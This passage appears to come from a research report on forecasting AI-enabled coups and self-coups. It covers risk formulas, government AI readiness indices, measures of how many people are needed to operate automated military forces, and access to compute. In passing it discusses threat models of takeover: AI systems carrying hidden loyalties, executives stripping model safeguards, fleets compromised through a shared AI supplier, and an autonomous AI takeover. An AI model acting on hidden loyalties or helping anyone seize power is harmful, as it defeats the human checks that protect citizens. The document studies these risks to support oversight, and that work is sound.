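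p = 1 − (1 − p_old)(1 − p_new)

Here p_old comes from a model of past coups and self-coups, and p_new is the risk of a seizure in which AI replaces people's cooperation. Suppose a poor country with a recent coup has a conventional risk of 6 percent and a new risk of 0.1 percent, for a total of 6.1 percent. A rich country with a highly automated army would have a conventional risk of 0.1 percent and a new risk of 1 percent, for a total of 1.1 percent. The historical data cover nearly all of the poor country's risk but less than a tenth of the rich country's. The formula treats the two routes as independent, which is only roughly true, and it doesn't provide a way to estimate p_new.

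### Substitutes for a record of events

Asking experts is the quickest way to get an estimate. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. It asked them how likely AI was to cause, by the end of 2050, an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62 percent among experts and 70 percent among superforecasters, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The survey shows that people can give estimates for events with little or no record, but the question covered many kinds of harm, so the answers cannot be converted into a risk of coups.

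A forecast depends heavily on the wording of the question. *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible*, a collection of forecasts from October 2025, lists a 25 percent chance on the forecasting platform Metaculus that the United States would not be a democracy by 2030. It also lists a 3 percent chance that Donald Trump would be in power beyond 2028. Both forecasts could be reasonable, since a country can stop being a democracy under a different leader. According to the collection, many of its questions lack ideal rules for deciding the answer. A question about AI-enabled seizures would be even harder to decide, because someone would have to judge how much AI had contributed.

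Nobody will be able to score the answers for a long time, either, whereas questions about ordinary coups resolve much sooner. For example, six forecasters on Metaculus estimated the chance of a successful coup in Africa or Latin America by February 2026. They gave 24 percent if the United States attacked Venezuela before 2026 and 14 percent if it did not. Metaculus ruled that both the attack and a coup had happened. A single result is almost no evidence of their skill, but a few dozen such questions would show which experts are well calibrated on coups. A survey could then give those experts more weight on questions about AI, although skill at forecasting ordinary coups may not carry over.

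A scenario model divides a possible seizure of power into steps and multiplies their estimated probabilities. Davidson did this informally on AXRP when he put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 percent, a figure he called "very made up". He suggested that the risk might involve two uncertain steps with a 40 percent chance each, which gives 16 percent, still in his rough range. The result would be 4 percent if each step had a 20 percent chance, and 36 percent if each had a 60 percent chance. He also wondered whether to add the risks from presidents and companies. Two independent routes at 16 percent each would give a total risk of 29 percent.

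Because there is so much room for disagreement, a scenario model's list of steps is more useful than its final probability. The list shows which assumption affects the result most and what evidence would change it. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends, the list should include a step in which courts, legislatures and the remaining soldiers fail to reverse the seizure. If they had a 50 percent chance of reversing it, Davidson's estimate would fall from 16 percent to 8 percent.

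Scenarios can also rely too heavily on historical analogies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden takeover by an AI system acting on its own to Chile's 1973 coup. The comparison illustrates how hard it can be to stop a well-organised conspiracy. But Chile's plotters were officers who already commanded soldiers, so the comparison cannot be used to estimate how likely an AI system would be to gain similar power.

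Earlier technologies offer historical analogies. Broadcasting is probably the best one for Singh's theory, because it changed how quickly plotters could reach an entire army. Researchers could test whether coups became more frequent or more successful as radio spread across countries. Arms manufacturing is a more reassuring comparison. Davidson knew of no arms company that had used its own weapons to stage a coup, and suggested that this was because weapons needed soldiers to use them and armies had several suppliers. AI could remove both obstacles, so the manufacturers' record may not apply to AI companies.

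Private armies have been more dangerous. Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenaries marched towards Moscow in 2023 before he called them off. Companies have also helped arrange coups abroad, including in the "banana republics" where American fruit firms had interests. Such cases can help forecasters identify warning signs, but there are too few to estimate how often these events happen.

Near misses could eventually provide better evidence, because they should be more common than seizures of power. Examples would include an official who refused an order to use an automated system against political opponents, an audit that found a hidden loyalty in an AI system, and an executive who tried to remove a model's safeguards for private use. Forethought recommends that governments keep logs of their AI use, report suspicious behaviour by AI systems to oversight bodies, and protect whistleblowers in national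 security. These measures are meant to prevent abuse, but they would also produce records of near misses, which forecasters lack.

Forecasting seizures from near misses would require an estimate of how often a near miss becomes a seizure. Ten near misses a year would imply one seizure every five years if one in 50 succeeded, but only one every century if one in 1,000 did. Reporting would also be uneven. A country with independent auditors might record many near misses, while one whose leader had already silenced its auditors would record none, so some of the most dangerous countries could have the lowest counts.

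## What do government AI indices measure, and do they predict political risk?

A government AI index scores countries on how well placed they are to use AI. The scores mainly reflect wealth, education, internet access and regulation. They are weak evidence of whether a government could work without its AI systems or who controls those systems, which matter more for an AI-enabled seizure of power. The scores would be convenient to add to a coup model because they cover nearly every country, but so far there is little reason to expect them to improve forecasts.

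### The main indices

The consultancy Oxford Insights publishes the Government AI Readiness Index. The latest edition, by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), scores 195 countries on 69 indicators grouped into six pillars. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The new one measures how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public", which also covers schools, hospitals and private industry.

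The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* covers 174 economies. Its indicators include telephone lines, tariffs and postal reliability, but none measures whether a government uses AI. Several are based on people's perceptions, and the IMF advises against using the scores to rank countries.

Studies of AI readiness often use the United Nations' E-Government Development Index (EGDI), an older index that isn't about AI. Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026) reports that South Korea ranked first in the edition released in November 2026, and that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were also in the top ten.

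| Index | Coverage | Components | Weighting | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index | 195 countries | Policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, resilience | Apparently unequal | Roughly every year |
| AI Preparedness Index | 174 economies | Digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, regulation and ethics | Equal | 2023 only |
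| E-Government Development Index | 194 countries | Online services, telecommunications, human capital | Equal | Every two years |

Stanford University also compares countries in its Global AI Vibrancy Ranking. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) lists it among measures of AI development and adoption. Stanford's country data include private investment, research papers and skills, so they describe a country's AI industry better than they describe its government.

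The 2024 edition of the readiness index weighted all pillars equally, according to *Data Critique*. The weights now seem to differ. Denmark's six pillar scores average 80.0 and China's 77.2, yet China ranks 8th and Denmark 11th. China is ahead only on infrastructure and on development and diffusion, so those two pillars probably count for more.

### Readiness, adoption, dependence and control

Readiness means that a government has what it needs to use AI, and adoption means that its offices use it. Dependence means that an office could not do its work if its AI system were switched off. Central control concerns who can change the system or direct what it does.

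A tax office with fast internet and trained staff but no AI is ready to adopt it. If inspectors start using a chatbot to summarise documents, the office has adopted AI but could stop using it at any time. If the office then dismisses half its inspectors because software now selects whom to audit, it depends on the software. If one official in the president's office can change the software's rules, that official can target opposition donors without persuading any inspectors to help.

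Brazil's Alice software checks public purchases for signs of fraud, and in 2023 it analysed nearly 191,000 of them, according to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026). It cut the time needed to process an audit from 400 days to 8. Going back to the old method would be difficult, which suggests that the audit process now depends on Alice. Anyone able to exclude one ministry's contracts from such a system could weaken an important check on that ministry without any auditor's cooperation.

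The readiness index's Public Sector Adoption pillar also covers digital policy and e-government. China scores 49 on this pillar, well below Uganda (71), Bhutan (73) and Bangladesh (83). Iida and colleagues say they have limited access to data on China's deployments and think its overall rank is probably too low. The pillar therefore partly measures how much a government publishes.

Even an accurate adoption score would not show who controls a government's AI. Estonia and the UAE have almost identical scores on the same pillar, 99.6 and 97.3. But Aldane reports in *UAE creates dedicated AI and data authority* that the UAE is creating a single national authority for public data and government AI, while Estonia's central list shows almost 170 AI uses across nearly 60 institutions. This doesn't prove that control in Estonia is dispersed, because many institutions could rely on one supplier, but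 a forecaster needs to know about this kind of difference.

### When a high score means better safeguards

A high readiness score can also reflect rules that make AI harder to abuse. The World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice* compares countries' AIPI scores with those predicted from the sophistication of their economies. Twenty-four countries score higher than predicted, and regulation and ethics is the main reason in every income group. Rwanda, the only low-income country among them, has a Responsible AI Office and privacy laws that meet international standards. If such rules work, Rwanda's higher score should go with a lower risk.

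The AIPI also includes "voice and accountability", a measure of political freedom. A high score therefore partly reflects democracy, which most coup models already include.

Combining capability and safeguards in one number can hide the effects of both. Suppose one country scores 80 for capability and 20 for safeguards, while another scores 20 and 80, so both average 50. If capability raises the risk of a seizure of power and safeguards lower it by the same amount, the average will appear to have no effect. The Portulans Institute separates indices of AI development and adoption from indices of AI governance. A researcher could estimate the two effects separately by using one index from each group.

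A high score for AI governance leaves it unclear whether the rules constrain the country's leader. Saudi Arabia scores 93 and China 91 on the readiness index's governance pillar, compared with 83 for the United States and 77 for Canada. A law that stops companies from misusing personal data may not stop a president from doing the same. Rules also need enforcement, but among 36 OECD countries, only 14 require a risk assessment before the government deploys an AI system, and only 11 audit systems afterwards.

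### Does readiness go with power?

In *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?*, Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI readiness is associated with diplomatic influence and effective government. They used the 2023 readiness scores for 193 countries, although most of their comparisons cover the roughly 149 countries with complete data. The readiness index correlated at 0.86 with the AIPI and 0.89 with the EGDI, which they take as evidence that the indices measure the same underlying capacity. This is a warning for forecasters, because an AI index ranks countries much as an index of government websites, internet access and schooling does.

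Countries with high readiness also had much better digital government. A combined readiness score accounted for about 82 percent of the variation in the EGDI. The paper also gives 0.82 as the standardised coefficient, but the two figures can't both be right, because with a single predictor the share explained is the square of that coefficient. The paper acknowledges that the readiness index and the EGDI share some components, so the result is close to circular. Readiness had a correlation of 0.65 with a World Bank measure of political stability, which is a more independent outcome, but rich countries tend to do well on both.

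The researchers then tested whether countries whose readiness rose had better outcomes a year later. They found effects close to zero across about 495 country-years between 2019 and 2023. They also compared outcomes up to three years before and after each country adopted its first national AI strategy, and found no clear effect. They conclude that readiness indicates a capacity that countries might use later and has not been shown to drive influence now.

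These null results are weak evidence too. The EGDI comes out every two years, and the researchers filled the gaps by repeating the last value, so in those years the outcome could not change even if readiness did. The EGDI is also a poor stand-in for diplomatic influence and a worse one for coup risk.

### Why AI scores are hard to add to a coup model

The IMF's *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge* (2024) noted that wealthier economies tend to be better equipped for AI. Wealthier economies also have fewer coups. In a model that included readiness but not income, AI would probably appear to protect against coups, but only because the readiness score was a proxy for wealth.

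Including both creates another difficulty. If readiness and income nearly always rise together, few countries show what happens when one changes and the other doesn't, so the model cannot separate their effects precisely. In a linear regression, this overlap multiplies the variance of the readiness coefficient by the variance inflation factor:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of the variation in readiness that the other predictors explain. If the only other predictor is GDP per head, and its correlation with readiness is 0.9, then R² is 0.81 and the VIF is 1 / 0.19, or about 5.3. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the VIF, about 2.3. A coefficient of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.20 would be statistically significant, but the overlap would raise the standard error to 0.46, and the result could easily be due to chance. Getting back to 0.20 would take about 5.3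 times as much data, or 53 years of coups instead of ten. The formula is only approximate for the logistic regressions common in coup research, but overlap inflates standard errors there too.

A high VIF means that the new predictor contains little information that the model lacked. It doesn't bias the coefficient, and it needn't harm the forecasts. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues found no VIF above 3 in their main model, so collinearity multiplied its standard errors by at most 1.7. A coup model that already included the EGDI would have a worse problem, since a correlation of 0.89 gives a VIF of 4.8 even without other predictors.

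The series are also short. The readiness index has had eight editions since 2017, and few coups have happened in that time. The AIPI is available for only one year, so it cannot help a model that compares each country with itself over time. In December 2024 the IMF withdrew the scores of Afghanistan, Somalia and South Sudan, among others, because too many indicators were missing. A model that drops countries without a score leaves out some of the most fragile states.

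A change in an index's method can be mistaken for a change in the countries it ranks. Oxford Insights' *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (2024) used 39 indicators. The following year's edition used 40, and the latest uses 69 and replaced the index's three pillars with six. China rose from 23rd to 8th in the latest edition. Iida and colleagues attribute the rise to growing evidence of China's abilities, but the new indicators may explain part of it.

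Correcting an index's scores can change a country's rank as much as real progress can. Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index*, reported that the country had climbed to 49th. A month later Oxford Insights replaced the incorrect scores, and the Philippines moved up another six places to 43rd.

The EGDI has by far the longest record, with editions going back to 2001, but its scores are relative. According to the United Nations' *E-Government Survey 2024 Technical Appendix* (2024), a country's score for online services is its raw score minus the lowest raw score, divided by the range of raw scores. If the lowest country has 20 points and the highest has 100, a country with 60 points scores 0.50. If the highest country later reaches 120, the country with 60 points drops to 0.40, although its services haven't changed.

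### The test a new predictor has to pass

An AI measure belongs in a coup model only if it improves out-of-sample forecasts. To test this, researchers fit the same model with and without the measure, using the same countries and years, and compare the two sets of forecasts for later years. Each forecast can use only the scores available when it is dated, so one dated 1 January 2026 would use the readiness scores that Oxford Insights later withdrew.

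One way to compare the models is to add up the logarithms of the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

gain = Σ ln(pᵢ with AI) − Σ ln(pᵢ without AI)

Here pᵢ is the probability that a model assigned to the actual outcome in country-year i, either a coup attempt or no attempt. A positive gain means that adding the AI measure improved the forecasts.

Suppose the model without AI gives 300 country-years a risk of 5 percent each, and 15 of them have a coup attempt, which is about what the riskiest fifth of countries would produce in a decade. The model with AI gives half of these country-years a risk of 8 percent and the other half 2 percent. If the first half has 12 attempts and the second has 3, the gain is 3.0. A useless AI measure would produce a split at least this favourable less than 2 percent of the time. If the split is 10 to 5, the gain is only 0.1, and a useless measure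 would do at least that well about 15 percent of the time. Ten years of data might therefore not be enough to show that a measure works, even if it picks out countries with double the risk.

The model without AI should include income, regime type, past coups and preferably broadband access. If broadband access is left out, an apparent gain in forecast accuracy from adding AI readiness might come only from the spread of the internet. Researchers should run the test separately for self-coups, because AI could help a sitting leader more than rebellious officers.

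### Measuring government AI use directly

Direct measures of use may be easier to separate from income. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?* (September 2026) reports notable uses at every income level in a survey of governments in 60 economies. Uganda has an AI assistant that answers staff questions about human resources, and the Democratic Republic of Congo uses AI to help mark state exams. But 44 percent of governments' internal AI use was by individual officials doing occasional tasks, such as summarising documents, and their offices could probably manage without it.

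Asking whether a government uses AI at all no longer separates countries well. The OECD found that 35 of the 36 member countries it surveyed used AI in at least one area of government. Asking about specific uses is more informative, since 31 countries used AI for internal processes but only 13 for policymaking. The United States and Germany did not take part in the survey, and most of the answers describe 2023 and 2024.

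Some governments publish inventories of their AI systems. Only six of the 36 OECD countries have an open register, and only Australia, Canada and Estonia require agencies to report their uses to a central list. The Dutch register contains more than 1,300 algorithms and the British one contains 131. The Dutch government is unlikely to use ten times as much AI as the British, so the registers probably differ in what they cover and how fully agencies report. A forecaster who used the raw counts would therefore be partly measuring openness.

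Procurement records could show when a government bought a system and from whom. The contracts might also show who can update it and how hard it would be to replace. But procurement records miss systems that governments build themselves and "shadow AI", which officials use through personal accounts without approval. Only 21 of the 36 countries provide central support for buying AI, so the records may be scattered across many agencies.

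AI companies could publish usage by country, but the totals would combine officials' use with everyone else's. They would also miss open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, that governments run on their own computers. Self-hosting shifts control from the company, which can cut off a president who abuses its service, to whoever runs the government's servers.

| Source | Who produces it | Adoption | Dependence | Central control |
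|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness and e-government indices | Oxford Insights, IMF, United Nations | Partly | No | No |
| Surveys of governments | OECD, World Bank | Yes | Little | Partly |
| Inventories of AI uses | Governments | Yes | Little | Partly |
| Procurement records | Government buyers | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Usage data | AI companies | Partly | No | No |
| Surveys of civil servants | Governments or researchers | Yes | If asked | If asked |

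Surveys could fill the largest gaps by asking civil servants whether their office could do its work for a month if the AI system were switched off, and who can change the system's instructions and who has to approve the change. Civil servants may know the answers better than the ministry that fills in an international questionnaire, though in a repressive country they may be afraid to give them.

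None of these sources is likely to reveal much about intelligence services, police or armies, which have strong reasons to keep their systems secret. A government could publish every civilian use of AI and still leave out the uses that matter most in a seizure of power. Forecasters should treat unreported security uses as missing data. Entering them as zeros would give the most secretive governments the same score as governments that don't use AI for security.

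## How could the automation of armies and police be measured?

Researchers would have to estimate how much force a small group could use if everyone else in the army and police refused to help. No existing dataset measures this, and arms registers count weapons without showing how many people it takes to use them. Researchers could still build a rough score from facts about crews, command rules and suppliers, at least for countries that publish them.

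### How many people have to agree?

Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, writes that his main fear about such weapons is too few "fingers on the button". Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, means that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. One way to turn this into a quantity is

K(n) = the most force that any group of n people could use if everyone else did nothing

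In an army of 100,000 soldiers with rifles, 50 people can use 50 rifles, so K(50) is 0.05 percent of the army's force. Tanks and aircraft raise the figure, because a small crew controls a lot of firepower. If one person could command every weapon directly, K(1) would be 100 percent.

A country could be at risk long before that point, as a reader of Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression* (2016) pointed out in a comment. If riot-control robots needed remote operators, a ruler could employ fewer operators than riot police, monitor them through digital records, and put them in a few buildings where a small number of armed loyalists could watch them. A good measure would therefore record both the number of operators and how easily someone could coerce them.

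### Why counts of drones mislead

Autonomous systems may let one soldier do the work of many, an attraction noted in *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (Arkin and Sukhatme, 2016). The number of drones a country owns does not show how much labor they save, because most drones still need pilots, technicians and officers who pass on orders. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) notes that weapons labeled "autonomous" have traditionally been remotely operated or autonomous only within a very narrow scope. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones that strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread.

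The same weapon can also operate with different amounts of human control. The Harop, an Israeli attack drone, can follow a radar signal and destroy its source without an operator, or a person can fly it remotely. An article on the website of CNAS (2019), an American security think tank, suggests that Azerbaijan probably flew its Harops remotely in 2016, while Israel may have let them find their own targets in Syria. An inventory of weapons would not show this difference. Even in autonomous mode, the Harop would be of little use for seizing a parliament, because it targets radars.

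Asking governments whether they have "fully autonomous weapons" would not help much either. Michael Horowitz, a specialist in military technology, complains in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that nobody knows what the phrase means. He describes Ukrainian weapons that can continue to the target if jamming cuts the data link in the last kilometre. Such a weapon is autonomous for part of its flight, but its crew could have refused to launch it.

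### Six indicators

More specific questions would bring researchers closer to K(n). The table lists six possible indicators, with a possible source for each and what that source would miss.

| Indicator | Possible source | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done without an operator | Manuals, tests and military exercises | Forces may use a weapon differently in a crisis |
| People needed per unit of force | Staffing tables and equipment inventories | Contractors, and staff whom several units share |
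| Who can authorise use and who can halt it | Laws, command regulations and parliamentary hearings | Software permissions may differ from the written rules |
| Domestic or external deployment | Police purchases, budgets and news reports | An army can quickly move drones from the border to the capital |
| Number of independent suppliers | Contracts and company reports | Different manufacturers may use the same AI model |
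| Legal limits on unlawful orders | Military codes, court rulings and software tests | A law may have no effect on how the software behaves |

When researchers measure the share of tasks that are automated, they should give the most weight to steps at which a person could refuse. Automatic target selection and firing remove many more chances to refuse than automatic navigation does.

Forethought recommends that no single person should control enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Orders to these systems would pass through several officials or need approval from several senior ones, possibly with a judicial veto. Amodei also suggests oversight by branches of government other than the executive. The number of approvers is not a sufficient measure, because five relatives appointed by the president would effectively act as one. Researchers should also record whether the leader can dismiss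 the approvers, and whether anyone outside the leader's control can shut the system down.

The number of suppliers matters because one supplier's hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect a whole fleet. Forethought warns that if one developer's AI designs most military systems, those systems may share vulnerabilities, and an attacker might be able to compromise the majority by exploiting only a few vulnerabilities. Two drone manufacturers that rely on the same AI model should therefore count as one supplier.

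Legal protection can also weaken without any change in the law. American soldiers learn that they do not have to follow unlawful orders, but autonomous weapons "will not disobey orders", according to an article in War on the Rocks. That is truer of current systems than of every possible one. Forethought says that today's military AI follows instructions and leaves legal compliance to human operators, but it wants future systems to refuse some orders. Researchers should therefore ask whether independent testers have given the software unlawful orders, and what it did.

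### Two countries with the same drones

Suppose countries A and B each have 1,000 identical drones. Country A needs three people per drone and splits its drones equally among ten brigades. In each brigade, two officers have to approve any use. Country B needs one operator and one technician for every 50 drones, and the president alone approves their use.

K(50) is the share of a country's drones that 50 people, not including the president, could put into action. In country A, two of the 50 would have to be the officers of one brigade, and the other 48 could operate 16 drones, so K(50) is 1.6 percent. In country B, 40 people could operate the whole fleet, so K(50) is 100 percent. An arms register would show no difference between the two countries.

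Approval rules matter as well as the number of people. If country A adopted B's crews but kept its own rules, each brigade would need six people, so 48 people could operate eight brigades, or 800 drones. Judged by the number of people alone, A would look almost as exposed as B, but 16 of the 48 would be officers who all have to approve an illegal order, and the leader might not find 16 who are willing.

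A second score can account for this. Suppose each officer has a 50 percent chance of approving an illegal order, the officers decide independently, and crews obey once both officers approve. Each brigade then has a 25 percent chance of taking part.

| | People needed | Approval | Drones that 50 people can use | Average number of drones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 3 per drone | Two officers in each brigade | 16 | 250 |
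| Country A with B's crews | 2 per 50 drones | Two officers in each brigade | 800 | 250 |
| Country B | 2 per 50 drones | The president alone | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In practice, officers tend to follow one another, as Singh argues. If all 20 made the same choice, the average in country A would rise to 500, because there would be an even chance of getting every drone or none. The approval score is therefore less certain than the crew score, which depends mainly on staffing.

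The risk in country B could be lower if an official whom the president cannot dismiss were able to ground the drones. If that official had a 60 percent chance of doing so in time, the average would fall from 1,000 drones to 400. The official would need a working way to ground them, because a legal right to do so is useless if the president's staff run the software.

### What existing data cover

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has a database of international transfers of major weapons since 1950. According to SIPRI's *Coverage*, the database includes unmanned reconnaissance and surveillance aircraft only if they weigh at least 20 kilograms when loaded. It omits small arms, most components and anything a country makes for itself. A country that builds thousands of small drones from imported parts could therefore appear to have none. SIPRI also catalogued autonomous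 weapon systems in 2017, but it did so only once, so the catalogue doesn't provide yearly data for each country.

*How big is the International Arms Trade* (World Peace Foundation, 2018) points out that the United Nations arms register leaves out command, communications and surveillance systems, and that China, France and Italy failed to report to it for 2015. The omitted systems are the ones most likely to show who can direct a fleet.

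*The Military Balance* (2026), from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, covers the forces and equipment of over 170 countries. The series dates back to 1959, so researchers could use it to track the number of soldiers per vehicle or aircraft over decades. A falling ratio could mean automation, but it could also mean that a country had disbanded infantry units or bought equipment it cannot staff.

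The Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology* presents an index of surveillance covering 176 countries. *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022) extended it to 179, using evidence from 2012 to 2022. At least 97 governments were using AI or big data for public surveillance. Facial recognition was the most common type, in 78 countries, followed by smart policing in 69, "smart city" or "safe city" systems in 64 and social media surveillance in 38.

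Those figures add up to 249, so the 97 governments used an average of about 2.6 of the four types. A yes-or-no measure therefore hides a lot of variation. Feldstein did not separate lawful from unlawful uses, and left out private surveillance and automated border control. The index also relies on public evidence, which secretive governments may limit. It can suggest where a ruler could find opponents without informers, but it does not show whether the ruler could use force against them without police.

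The best model for a dataset on command is De Bruin's (2021) research on rival security forces, which recorded how rulers commanded, staffed, equipped and deployed 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. Researchers could add questions about automated units to the same framework. *States, the security sector, and the monopoly of violence* (Carey, Mitchell and Lowe) covers pro-government militias worldwide, which would help identify rulers who can already use force without the regular army. *The Security-Force Ethnicity (SFE) Project* (Thurber) tracks the ethnic composition of Middle Eastern militaries from 1946 to 2013, which may indicate how much a ruler depends on one loyal group.

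Records of disobedience could show which human decisions are worth measuring. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues (2026) introduced a dataset of such records in *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013*. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) argue in *Disaggregating Defection* that earlier measures lumped together different kinds of disloyalty. In an abstract of that research, Dahl reports that security forces shirk or quit more often when they face nonviolent campaigns, and desert or switch sides more often when they face violent ones. Shirking is easy to overlook, but in South Korea in 2024 passive soldiers and police gave lawmakers time to vote. A machine that carries out every order at full speed would remove that protection, even if no soldier would have openly mutinied.

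| Dataset | Countries | Years | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIPRI arms transfers | Worldwide | 1950 onward | Imports of larger drones |
| IISS | Over 170 | Since 1959 | Personnel and equipment |
| Feldstein | 179 | 2012–2022 | Types of AI surveillance |
| De Bruin | 110 | 1960–2010 | Command and rival forces |
| Thurber | Middle East | 1946–2013 | Ethnic composition of forces |
| Dahl and colleagues | Countries with campaigns | 1970–2013 | Past disloyalty |

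None of these datasets includes a count of police robots. De Bruin's data end two years before Feldstein's evidence begins, so nobody can combine data on command structures and AI surveillance for the same year without extending one of the two datasets.

### Changes in late 2026

The United States is reorganising its drone forces, which could improve the data but make new figures harder to compare with old ones. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo dated 30 November sets a target for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The plan includes new career fields for robotics. If the Pentagon publishes staffing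 by career field, researchers could estimate how many people it takes to run a given number of machines.

The plan does not settle who would authorise the use of unmanned forces. The command's approved mission is mainly to build and sustain them. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up its own component command. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but the officials behind the memo wrote that the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not legislate. Researchers should therefore record the legal basis of each power as well as the organisation chart.

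Russia has also set up dedicated Unmanned Systems Forces, according to Defence24's *Global military balance in 2026*. Moving existing drone units into a new organisation can look like a sudden increase in automation even if the machines and crews are the same.

An international agreement might eventually provide common definitions, but not soon. At the Geneva talks on 21 November, governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. About 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Any of the 128 countries that have ratified the convention governing the talks can block a decision.

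Until countries reach an accord on autonomous weapons, researchers will have to write their own definitions and rely on voluntary disclosure. A country's position in the Geneva talks is a poor substitute for data on its forces, since some supporters of a ban may have no autonomous weapons to give up. Even a strong accord might leave out the police, because the debate has focused more on war than on how rulers could use the weapons at home.

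### Safer from the army, less safe from the leader

Automation could also protect a legitimate government. Reliable machines under lawful control might have left the commander of Niger's presidential guard with too few people or weapons to attempt his 2023 coup. If no officer can use the machines without independent approval, automation could lower the risk of a military coup without making a self-coup easier.

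A reader commenting on *On AI weapons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that greater stability for decent governments would not make up for more abuse by authoritarian ones. The reader writes that decent but weak governments could not afford enough of the weapons and face fewer violent revolts anyway. Cheap drones weaken the point about cost, and the point about revolts matters less for coups, because elected governments in poor countries do face threats from their own officers. But these governments may be the least able to keep independent control of automated forces.

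The effect of automation on the risk of a coup or self-coup depends on who controls the machines. If they obey the president alone, officers have less force to use against the president and less power to refuse an illegal order. Suppose automation under the president's control cuts a country's annual risk of a coup attempt from 3 to 1.5 percent but raises its risk of a self-coup from 1 to 3 percent. The forecast from a model that covers only coup attempts would fall by half, although the combined risk had risen from about 4 to 4.5 percent. If a general controlled the machines instead, the risk of a coup might rise.

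Automation may also remove a weakness in ordinary coup-proofing. *Military Defection* (Dahl 2016) found that security forces were more likely to side with protesters where the ruler had used a broad set of measures against coups. Machines could protect a ruler from both officers and protesters. The risk of a coup might rise before it falls, though, because officers who expect to lose their influence have a reason to act while they still command soldiers. Researchers should therefore record when a government announces automation as well as when the machines arrive.

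Researchers could start testing the opposite effects now by using presidential guards as a stand-in for automated forces. They could identify guards under a leader's direct command from De Bruin's data and compare them with Goldsmith's list of self-coups, which covers the same years. If countries with such guards have fewer successful coups but more self-coups, the argument about automation becomes more plausible. The comparison would have to account for leaders who create guards because they already fear a coup. Guards are also an imperfect stand-in because they can change sides, as Niger's did, whereas machines might keep obeying whoever controls their software.

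## How could access to frontier AI and computing power be measured?

Researchers can estimate which countries have the chips that train and run advanced AI, and which companies own them. They know much less about who is allowed to use the best models, and that access probably matters more for a seizure of power. Every public dataset misses part of the world's capacity, and the figures go out of date within months.

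### Four kinds of access

A country can have AI chips on its soil, and its companies can own chips at home or abroad. Its government can have legal power over the companies that own or run the chips, and its people can have permission to use the best models. A country can have some of these without the others. Suppose a Singaporean company owns chips in a Malaysian data centre. An American cloud provider runs the site and rents it to an American AI developer, so the United States has legal power over both the provider and the developer. The developer offers its strongest model only to approved organisations, including a British bank.

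Real countries show similar splits between where companies are based and where the work is done. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 positions, from raw materials to finished services. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine of these positions, but only one involves work in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four positions, including chip assembly and testing, while Vietnamese companies hold one.

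The kind of access that matters depends on who is trying to take power. A president can send police to a data centre in the capital, but a foreign company that runs it remotely may be able to lock the president's staff out. Foreign operation can therefore check the host country's leader, but it also gives influence to the operator's home government.

### Where are the chips?

The public cloud, where anyone can rent computing power, is the easiest part to map because the providers advertise what they offer. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权*, a paper on "compute sovereignty", studied nine providers with about 70 percent of the global market. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes the method, in which researchers list each provider's cloud regions (clusters of large data centres), look up which AI chips customers can rent in each, and add up the regions by country.

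The team found 225 cloud regions, 132 of which had AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Those 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training models. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) had called countries with training chips the "Compute North", those with chips better suited to running existing models the "Compute South", and those with no AI chips in the public cloud the "Compute Desert".

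This map shows which types of chip are available but not how many, so a country with 500 chips looks the same as one with 50,000. The nine providers cover about 70 percent of the public cloud market, and the method excludes private and government clusters, so the share of all AI capacity that it misses is unknown.

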